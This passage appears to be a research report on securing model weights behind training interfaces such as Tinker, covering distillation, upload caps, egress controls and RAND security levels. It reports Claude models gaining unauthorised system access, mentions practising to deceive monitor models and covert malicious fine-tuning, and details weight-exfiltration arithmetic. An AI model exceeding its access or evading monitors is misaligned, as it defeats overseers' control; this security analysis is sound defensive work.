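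Response times can leak information more subtly. Tinker's server caches recently processed text, so it scores the end of a long prompt faster if it has just processed the beginning. If two users shared a cache, one could learn from a fast reply that the other had recently sent the same text. Adapters that change the attention layers limit this leak, because values cached under one adapter are wrong for another. But people who sample from the unmodified base model could in principle share cached values. Thinking Machines Lab does not say in its reference whether they do.

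Rounding is another possible channel. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on batch size, so other people's traffic may very slightly change a user's logprobs. These shifts seem unlikely to reveal anyone's text by themselves.

An attacker who can run their own program on the server can learn more. According to Carlini and colleagues, Wei and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone on the same machine as a model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. This is a good reason to keep arbitrary code off the machines that hold secret weights, and Tinker's users don't run their own programs on those machines.

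### Copying abilities

None of these precautions stops a user from copying a model's abilities through distillation. Distillation needs only sampled text, so any service that answers questions is exposed, including ordinary chat. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing part of a model's weights poses a greater threat than distillation. Distillation looks like the more serious problem for now, because extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would have cost an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 without producing a working model, whereas a competitor that buys good answers can train on them immediately.

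A training interface makes distillation more efficient. One logprob per token reveals very little about the teacher's weights, but it is enough for on-policy distillation. Logprobs for several alternatives add more detail at each position. Finlayson and colleagues thought that making complete outputs easier to obtain would add little harm, because distillation was already a known threat. That was a reasonable view of chat APIs in 2024, but a service that can score a student's text in bulk, as Tinker can, is a better teacher than those APIs.

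On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), one US official says Washington sees it as the main reason China has narrowed the gap with the US, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

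Distillation is less of a concern for a laboratory's internal interface than for a public one, because employees have fewer uses for an imitation of the model. But an employee who can sample without limit could still take out enough text to train one.

### Weakening safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes without the user intending it, so providers screen training data and test finished models. If the weights stay on a server, the provider can at least delete a harmful adapter or close an account, whereas releasing open weights is irreversible, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges.

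### Exposure and research value

The table compares what each output reveals with what researchers would lose without it. It covers the case where the base model is secret and the server software has no flaws.

| What the user gets | What it depends on | What it exposes | Research value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | A random draw from the logits | Abilities, through distillation; little about the weights unless users can set biases | Essential for evaluation and reinforcement learning |
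| One logprob per token | The final hidden state and the unembedding matrix | Abilities, because it can grade a student's text; very little about the weights per call | Essential for most losses |
| Logprobs for many chosen tokens | The same, seen from many directions | The hidden width, the last layer up to a transformation, and the final hidden state | High for distillation and multiple-choice losses, which usually need only a few tokens |
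| Loss and training metrics | The logprobs and, in some models, the choice of experts | Small facts about the architecture | Useful for spotting failed runs |
| Permission to update an adapter | Gradients that stay on the server | Safeguards, which training can weaken | Essential, as the purpose of the service |
| Downloaded adapters | Every gradient in the run | Projected gradients and compressed activations in early checkpoints; an unknown amount about the weights in later ones | Moderate, mainly for studying the adapter itself |
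| Activations | All the layers up to that point | Whole weight matrices, if the user collects enough of them | Essential for most interpretability research |
| Results of a traced loss | Logprobs and the user's own data | Nothing beyond the logprobs | Moderate, since it mostly saves time |
| Results of arbitrary code beside the model | Anything the code can read | Potentially all the weights | High for experiments that no fixed set of calls supports |

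## How much data can leave through the interface, and can it be capped?

A list of permitted outputs protects the weights only if the server software works as intended. An attacker who takes over the server, or finds a bug that makes it return things it shouldn't, can bypass the list. A limit on output bandwidth can still help, because it restricts how much data leaves, whatever that data contains.

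*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues for limiting how much data can leave servers that answer the public. Emails and source code are small enough to steal quickly, but a model's weights are enormous. If the total leaving the protected machines is far smaller than the weights, nobody can get a full copy out by that route. Encrypting the data or hiding it in ordinary replies doesn't help the attacker, because n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ messages. The defender only has to count the outgoing data, on equipment that the server can't control, because a compromised server could ignore its own limit.

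Greenblatt guessed there was a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful defence. He noted that he was not a security expert.

A cap too loose to prevent theft can still slow it down. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks by their speed. A fast leak is over before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives security staff time to intervene, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model no longer worth having.

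### A budget for a 70-billion-parameter model

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 140 GB, or about 1.1 trillion bits, while a sampled token carries at most 17 bits. Thinking Machines Lab specifies 32-bit logprobs for the alternative tokens that Tinker's server can draw, and the table assumes 32 bits for every logprob.

| Output | Size | Amount that equals the model in volume |
|---|---|---|
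| One sampled token | 17 bits | 66 billion tokens |
| One token with its logprob | 49 bits | 23 billion tokens |
| Twenty alternative tokens with logprobs | 980 bits | 1.1 billion positions |
| Activations from all 80 layers for one token | 10.5 million bits | 107,000 tokens |
| One rank-32 adapter | 0.83 GB | About 170 downloads |

A single adapter is 0.6 percent of the model, as much data as 390 million sampled tokens without logprobs.

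These figures assume compact binary data. A logprob written as ten characters of text takes 80 bits instead of 32. The cap has to count everything that crosses the boundary, including formatting and message headers, because an attacker who controls the server could hide data in those parts too.

### Where the counting argument can fail

The argument assumes that the defender counts every route out, that weights don't compress far, and that a partial copy is worth little.

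Counting every route is difficult because training machines have many connections besides the interface. They may send logs to a monitoring service, copy checkpoints to backup storage and accept remote logins from engineers. Even a route believed to be closed may be open. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside organisation's test environment, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A cap on the intended exit would not have covered that connection, though the incidents weren't weight thefts.

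A network cap also can't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. Greenblatt would still count it as a big win if attackers had to resort to physical theft. Attackers might also leave the weights where they are and use the hacked machines to run the model without monitoring. Greenblatt thought this could cause huge problems but was probably much less bad than theft of the weights.

The assumption about compression is weaker. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a copy could be if the thief retrained it afterwards. The researchers reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6 percent. A model with random weights still scored no better than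 chance after the same retraining, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the original model's ability. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

At 16-fold compression, the 70-billion-parameter model would shrink from 140 GB to about 9 GB. Brown and colleagues suggest that a Llama model of this size might even compress 160-fold, to 0.9 GB, about the size of one adapter. The evidence for that is much weaker, because they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but not how well the compressed model worked. If a network can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, as earlier research estimated, a copy with 0.1 bits per weight could keep at most a twentieth of what a fully trained model had memorised. Even a 16-fold copy might lose rare facts that MMLU doesn't test, but a cautious provider should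 still plan for a 9 GB copy.

The thief needs even less data if they already have a closely related model. For example, if the secret model is a public base with a private adapter, they need only the adapter.

Brown and colleagues use a simple model of theft to show why compression matters. They calculate how many days the theft takes by dividing the compressed size by the amount the attacker can send each day, and they assume a fixed daily chance of detection. If the attacker can send 1 GB a day and the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, an uncompressed 140 GB copy takes 140 days, and the attacker has about a 25 percent chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the copy 16-fold cuts the time to about nine days and raises that chance to 92 percent.

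They also assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. That seems reasonable for weights, since part of a model doesn't work on its own. But an attacker can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its text, and this takes very little data. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on certain high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month. At 4,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts take up 85 MB, or 0.06 percent of the size of the 70-billion-parameter model. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent most research.

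### Ordinary research exceeds a strict cap

In a reinforcement learning run with 1,000 steps, each using 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens, the server samples about 2 billion tokens. If it sends one logprob with each token, the output totals 12.5 GB, or 9 percent of the model's volume. Without logprobs, the output totals 4.4 GB, or about 3 percent.

On Tinker, the training call then returns its own logprob for every target token, which adds 8.2 GB and brings the total to nearly 21 GB, or 15 percent of the model's size. One legitimate run therefore sends out more than twice as much data as a 16-fold compressed copy of the weights. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, the researcher would wait three weeks to receive the results.

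If 50 researchers each did one such run a week, about 1 TB would leave the server every week, over seven times the size of the uncompressed model. A stolen 9 GB copy would add less than 1 percent to this traffic. A cap low enough to prevent the theft would also stop the researchers' work.

Other kinds of research vary widely in how much data they need.

- Supervised training needs little. One pass through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens returns 3 million logprobs, or 12 MB.
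- Distillation can need a great deal. Returning 20 alternatives with logprobs at each of 2 billion positions takes about 250 GB, or 1.8 times the model's volume.
- Studying how a behaviour develops can also be expensive. A researcher who downloads an adapter after every tenth update of a 1,500-update run receives 124 GB, or 89 percent of the model.

Upload limits are more practical for larger models. For the 2.8 TB Kimi K3.1 Pro, 21 GB of output from the same number of tokens would be 0.7 percent of the model's size. Greenblatt later wrote that he found upload limits somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had moved towards smaller models. He thought this change mattered less than it seemed, because a chat service doesn't have to send users the model's reasoning. But a reinforcement learning client usually receives that reasoning, because it has to send the complete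 rollout back for training.

### What each remedy takes from the researcher

A provider can reduce the output in several ways. The table applies the main ones to the reinforcement learning run on the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Remedy | Output | Share of the model | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 GB | 15% | Nothing |
| Round logprobs to 16 bits | 12.5 GB | 9% | Almost nothing |
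| Round logprobs to 8 bits | 8.4 GB | 6% | Some accuracy in the loss |
| Compute losses on the server and return only text | 4.4 GB | 3% | Losses the server doesn't support, and the raw logprobs |
| Also compress the text | About 0.7 GB | 0.5% | Nothing more |
| Keep the client's program inside and let out 1,000 rollouts | 8.5 MB | 0.006% | Easy use of outside tools and services |
| Return only 100 summary figures per step | 0.4 MB | 0.0003% | The chance to read what the model wrote |

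**Rounding** logprobs is the easiest change. If 16 bits cover logprobs from 0 to −32 in equal steps, each step is about 0.0005, so rounding changes a probability by at most 0.03 percent, much less than many mismatches between a sampler and a trainer. With 8 bits, each step is 0.125 and the probability can be wrong by about 6 percent. That is enough to disturb importance ratios and could hide the small differences researchers use to check whether their data is stale.

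**Server-side losses** save more because the server already has both sets of logprobs. It can store the sampler's values and let the client refer to them by number, much as Tinker's `stable_reinforce` loss does with its stored information. The server can also return averages, such as the divergence between sampler and trainer. Researchers can't use two-pass custom losses, including preference losses that compare replies, unless the provider builds them into the server.

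**Compressing the text** lets the researcher receive all of it in fewer bits, although it uses extra computation. A language model can help because text it predicts well needs few bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that a small model losslessly compressed real chatbot replies to about 18 percent of their original size. Adding adapters trained on particular subjects reduced this to about 9 percent, or roughly 3 bits per token if a token averages four characters. Training rollouts may compress less well, particularly if the model being trained explores unusual answers. The machine that decompresses the text needs a copy of the small model, so the provider can't use a model it wants to keep secret.

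**Moving the client's program inside the protected network** reduces the output far more. The program runs on a machine separate from the server, receives rollouts and logprobs at full speed, and computes the rewards. The strict cap applies only to what leaves the protected network. The researcher can still use every training call and write any loss the interface allows. They can also export 1,000 complete rollouts, about 3 million words, which is more than most people would read.

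The disadvantage is that the researcher has to work on the provider's machine. Getting rewards from another company's model would mean sending rollouts across the boundary, which would use up the cap. Coding assistants that run elsewhere and agents that need to search the web would also use it up. The provider also has to make sure the client's machine can't reach the weight files, or the move would give the researcher's program more access than before.

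**Returning only summaries** makes the output tiny but suits alignment research poorly. The average reward may rise because the model has solved the task or because it has learned to cheat the grader, and researchers often have to read the replies to tell which. A second model inside the network could read them and write a report, but the researcher would have to trust that model's judgement.

Keeping adapters on the server reduces outgoing data by 0.83 GB for every download avoided, and researchers lose fairly little because they can still sample from any checkpoint.

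**A quota for each person** doesn't reduce anyone's need for data, and it protects the weights only if the quotas add up to a safe total. If 50 people may each take out 1 percent of the model's volume a month, someone who controls all their accounts can take out half of it in a month. A laboratory can verify its employees more easily than a public service can verify its customers, but an AI agent working for several employees might still have access to several quotas. Quotas are more useful for detection, because security staff can notice a sudden doubling of one person's output far more easily in that person's account than in the total for 50 people.

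Even the better combinations may not guarantee a small model's security. If 50 researchers each do one run a week and export 1,000 rollouts per run, they take out about 22 GB a year, which is more than two compressed copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. A copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 350 GB at one bit per parameter, so the same exports would equal only 6 percent of it. A strict yearly cap therefore looks practical for the largest models if rollouts stay inside. For smaller models, a cap mostly gives security staff more time to detect a theft.

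### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, it announced that it was restricting the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these "egress bandwidth controls" as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new security measures.

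Anthropic gave three reasons for the controls. Setting them up had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before being detected. The controls were also a step towards airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, in case it eventually needed to keep weights there. Its public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, adds that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

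In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed egress controls first among its notable security measures. The company claimed that they made copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but not that they prevented it. Anthropic repeated the description in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. None of these descriptions gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't compare it with a model's size or a researcher's needs.

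The February report also excludes some attackers from the protections' scope, including state attackers with advanced methods and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Researchers who can log into training machines would count as sophisticated insiders. A restricted training interface could change that, provided they had no other way to reach those machines.

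The August 2026 report still listed egress limits among ten controls, according to the commentary on it. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so the egress limits may have exceptions that the public can't see.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. But by October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell, although it had not added matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but didn't mention a training interface for researchers.

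Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Rinberg and colleagues found that this approach could greatly reduce how much data can be hidden in a model's replies.

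## Do security recommendations and laboratories favour such interfaces?

A restricted interface reduces the number of people who can reach a model's weights, whereas limits on outgoing data slow down a thief who has already reached them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) advises AI companies to let staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The advice covers researchers who fine-tune models, but RAND's outline of it does not specify which training operations the software should offer. A 2026 standard for the highest level of security does not settle whether anyone can secure fine-tuning that well. Redwood Research makes the explicit argument for a Tinker-style interface inside laboratories.

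### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies and government security specialists. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds to control access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, and a log of who used the weights |
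| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Copies only on a limited number of monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, who use the weights only through copy-resistant software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, and special hardware for every external interface |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |

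Centralising the copies of the weights comes first because a laboratory can't control access to copies it has lost track of. At SL2 the whole relevant development team can still access the weights, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks.

SL3 addresses insiders. RAND reasons that people use weights all the time but rarely need to read them freely, so the code that handles the weights should offer only simple operations and rely on as little outside software as possible. Each extra feature gives an attacker something more to try, and RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

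RAND's advice comes close to recommending a training interface. RAND wrote its security levels for five settings, including research that fine-tunes large models, and public APIs that offer logprobs and customer fine-tuning. If researchers may use the weights only through approved software, and their work is fine-tuning, the software has to train models as well as run them. But a job-level API, whose operations are simpler than Tinker's, would also meet that requirement. RAND's advice therefore supports keeping researchers away from the weights but leaves open how much freedom they should have over the training loop.

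Some of the SL3 measures would need adjusting for research. One limits how many times a single set of credentials can run the model. The modest reinforcement learning run that was priced earlier samples 51,200 replies, so a limit designed for chatbot users would stop it almost immediately.

At SL5, weights outside production would sit on an isolated network, and even people with approved access could not take out large amounts of data. Production models have to answer outside users, so RAND calls for new devices resembling hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that use a secret key on request but never release it. A device that did the same with model weights would be a very strict form of restricted interface, though RAND proposes it for serving models and doesn't mention training. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology.

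RAND's experts agreed on the lower levels but not on how far to go beyond them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces ease this conflict because researchers who lose direct access can keep working. The experts also disagreed about limits on output, which some thought very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others thought useless and damaging. Each side could be right about different models, because these limits interfere less with research on larger ones.

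### Standards since 2024

The SL5 Task Force is turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first revision, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adapts an existing US government catalogue of security controls to frontier AI, with the aim of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. As updated in June 2026, the standard has 43 controls. It starts with facilities, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan these years ahead.

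The standard's *Security Architecture* requires AI chips to run only authorised code. It also warns of composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each authorised, and says current chips have no mechanism to prevent them. This is a problem for training primitives, which are meant to let researchers combine operations freely. For example, `forward_backward` and `optim_step` keep gradients on the server. But a client can estimate the dot product of two examples' gradients by using these operations to take one small step on the first example, and calling `forward` before and after to see how the second example's loss changes.

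As a defence, the chip's own software could verify the sequence of tasks, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. This check seems easier to apply to a job-level API, where the provider knows the sequence in advance, than to a loop that the researcher writes. The standard's *Open Questions* include whether these mechanisms are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. The standard therefore neither recommends nor rules out a training interface at SL5.

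Standards bodies are working on security for the data centres that would house such a server. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, the level at which copy-resistant interfaces first appear. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft published in July 2026, examines threats to purpose-built AI infrastructure and gaps in its security. The European standards body ETSI has set security requirements for the platforms that host AI, including their interfaces, training processes and inference workloads (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*). Any restricted interface depends on this kind of security, because the restrictions fail if an attacker can take over the server.

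A training interface protects a laboratory's weights better than its other secrets. In a follow-up to its 2024 report, RAND examines algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. On Tinker, the client holds the data, the reward and the training loop, so a researcher knows the training recipe. The interface can hide the model's architecture, but Redwood Research suspects that architecture changes have been a minority of the algorithmic improvements since the transformer was invented.

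### What laboratories do with their own staff

Laboratories have long favoured giving outsiders access through interfaces. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* includes a company statement, apparently from OpenAI, saying that the company gives third parties access to its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights and source code.

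There is less public evidence about the access laboratories give their own researchers. Anthropic's egress limits and prototype isolated environments restrict where data can go. These measures would complement a training interface but don't require one. Thinking Machines says frontier laboratories use an API like Tinker internally, and Redwood Research lends this some support by saying that many AI company staff already knew about the design. But if Redwood's 90 percent guess is right, most researchers who fine-tune models there still have the older, direct kind of access to the weights.

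Redwood wants laboratories to stop most people from loading model weights, partly to prevent theft. Someone who can load the weights can also run the model without leaving a record of its outputs, or fine-tune it for a harmful purpose. They could also practise deceiving the company's monitor model, and then carry out a dangerous action undetected. If every call goes through a company-controlled server, the company can log all of this activity. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that do research.

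Redwood says the interface would leave two dangers. A researcher could try to hack the server, although Redwood thinks defending it is far easier than preventing misuse by people with direct access. The harder problem is covert malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model to behave badly without the company's monitors noticing. Redwood says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this. The number lists in the subliminal-learning experiments show how innocent such training data might look.

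Redwood expects researchers to accept the change. They already like central inference servers, which save them from hosting models themselves, and Redwood thinks Tinker is flexible enough that many would choose it even when they could have the weights.

### The case for giving outsiders access

Shevlane's structured access lets developers share a model's benefits while controlling its use, and Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to outside research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) extends the argument to models whose weights a developer might otherwise release. Open weights make important research possible and give more people access to AI, but developers can't recall them, and users can fine-tune away the safeguards. A hosted training interface lets outsiders do much of the same research while the developer can still withdraw access.

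Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a closed model, a good example of what outsiders can contribute. But outsiders get such access mostly through commercial services, and a provider can withdraw it, as OpenAI is doing.

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project. At the prices given earlier, that would pay for the example reinforcement learning run about 1,000 times on Qwen3-8B, but only 18 times on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company suggests studying when narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, whether early signs can predict reward hacking, and how to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning. The grants are for research on open-weight models, so they help pay for experiments but don't give researchers access to any laboratory's closed models.

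### Staged release and Inkling 2 Small

For a short time in November 2026, Tinker did offer training on a model whose weights nobody outside the company could download.

Thinking Machines had proposed this kind of arrangement on 31 July. Under its safe-release plan, the company considers both whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. Preparing the world poses a dilemma, because defenders learn to cope with a capable model by using it, but every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse it. The company therefore plans to widen access in stages. It might begin with a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and move on only when the evidence supports it. It also wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

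Thinking Machines had already briefly withheld one model's weights. Axios reported on 15 July that the company was previewing Inkling-Small and would release the weights after testing. The company released them on 30 July, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

Inkling-Small's successor, Inkling 2 Small, was much more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on an index of many tests, 18 more than Inkling-Small. On a test of office automation, it scored 46 percent, up from Inkling-Small's 5 percent. Thinking Machines planned its release as follows.

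| Stage | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|
| Before launch, under the name Fledge-Alpha | Use early versions through the coding tool OpenCode |
| From 5 November, on Tinker with closed weights | Sample from the model and train adapters, which stay on the server |
| The following week, after outside safety testing | Download the weights and their own checkpoints, and use both freely |

In the middle stage, testers could fine-tune the model on harmful examples to see which dangerous abilities came back, or use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on a risky task. Thinking Machines' assessment of the original Inkling had included a study of this kind, designed to bring out the worst the model could do. If a tester found something alarming in the new model, the company could still postpone the release of the weights, delete the harmful adapters and continue to offer the model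 under supervision.

Testing through Tinker could still underestimate the danger. A person with the weights can train all of them, while a tester on Tinker can train only adapters, which learn less from very large datasets. Testers who relied on Tinker's calls also couldn't examine activations. Evidence of danger would therefore have been a strong reason not to release the weights, but a reassuring result would have been a weaker reason to release them.

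The closed stage was also very short. Some agent tasks take up to five hours per attempt, so a synchronous training run, which waits for the slowest attempt before each update, would complete only about 33 updates in a week. Unexpected results can take much longer to appear. Outsiders had been fine-tuning OpenAI's models for well over a year before anyone reported emergent misalignment.

The week provides almost no evidence about whether the interface can protect weights from theft, because few attackers would put much effort into stealing a file they could soon download for free. It does show that a company can offer training primitives on a closed model and withhold checkpoints without redesigning its service.

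This was also not a hard test of the company's willingness to hold a model back. For the first Inkling models, Thinking Machines had mainly asked whether release would add to the risk from existing open models. Inkling 2 Small was on course to be the highest-scoring open model from outside China, so at least one Chinese open model already scored higher. The case for release was therefore fairly easy to make by that standard. A staged release of a model well ahead of every open competitor would be a much better test of the policy.

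### Objections from research practice

Many researchers worry that a restricted interface would make unexpected discoveries less likely. People often notice something odd while exploring a model's internals, and a service that returns only the values they request gives them fewer chances to do so. OpenAI's staff needed activations to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. But emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, the surprises that started two of the most active lines of research, were discovered in text that fine-tuned models produced. Access to the models' internals mattered more for explaining these behaviours than for discovering them.

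A provider could also let researchers look at part of a model's internals. One commenter on Redwood Research's post thinks a significant majority of interpretability research on frontier models would be possible if users could save and add activations at even one layer. Another commenter reports never having noticed a slowdown from such operations. A middle layer would be the safest choice, because activations from the end of the model could be combined with logprobs to recover the unembedding matrix.

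The volume of data is a bigger obstacle. The same discussion gives the example of a probe trained on a million activation vectors of 10,000 numbers each, which take up 20 GB at 16 bits per number. Sparse autoencoders commonly train on more than 500 million vectors, and 500 million vectors of that size would take up 10 TB, over three times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The data and much of the analysis would have to stay on the provider's machines. Researchers would then need to run more of their own code there, and Tinker would lose one of its main security advantages.

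A second worry is that **new ideas need calls that nobody has built**. Redwood Research replies that much of this work doesn't need a dangerous model. Researchers can test new optimizers and pretraining methods on small models, and performance engineers can usually work with early checkpoints of large ones. Only ideas that succeed there would need a new call on the protected model. Quantization may be an exception, since researchers might have to study the final model the company plans to deploy. The reply is also weaker for behaviour that appears mainly in the most capable models, because a researcher testing on weaker ones may never see a reason to request the call.

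Even when researchers know what they want, **their requests may wait behind product work**. Tinker's first users were AI researchers, but Thinking Machines says demand from companies has since shifted its focus towards speed, security and inference. Researchers still got many new logprob options in the same year. A laboratory's internal service should have less of this problem, because researchers would be its main customers. It could also let them write a new call themselves, test it on a public model and submit it for security review. That review would take staff time, and a laboratory racing competitors might be tempted to give the researcher the weights instead.

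Computing costs could create similar pressure. Redwood acknowledges that remote calls might be less efficient than direct training because of network delays and lost flexibility. It expects researchers to try harder to save computation as AI systems take over more of the research, which would make any inefficiency harder to tolerate. Batching on a shared server could offset the inefficiency for small adapter runs but would do little for full-parameter runs.

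The most serious objection is that exceptions accumulate. One team gets direct access to finish an urgent project, another needs activations, and after a few years the interface may be nearly as permissive as the system it replaced. Redwood Research argues that exceptions don't defeat the purpose, because if only 10 percent of researchers need the weights, security staff can concentrate on watching them.

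In a laboratory with 500 researchers, however, 10 percent is 50 people, more than the low tens that RAND's strictest experts would accept. The risk may also fall by less than 90 percent, because an insider who wants the weights will try to join the exempt group. RAND similarly points out that strong protection for most copies of the weights doesn't help if a thief can reach a less secure one.

New calls add risk too, because each one can combine with all the others. Six calls make 15 pairs for a security team to check, and twelve make 66, not counting longer sequences. A laboratory can slow this growth by giving every exception an expiry date and removing calls that few people use. RAND's SL3 measures also include security reviews and approval by more than one person for sensitive access. These rules work only if managers enforce them even when a deadline is close.
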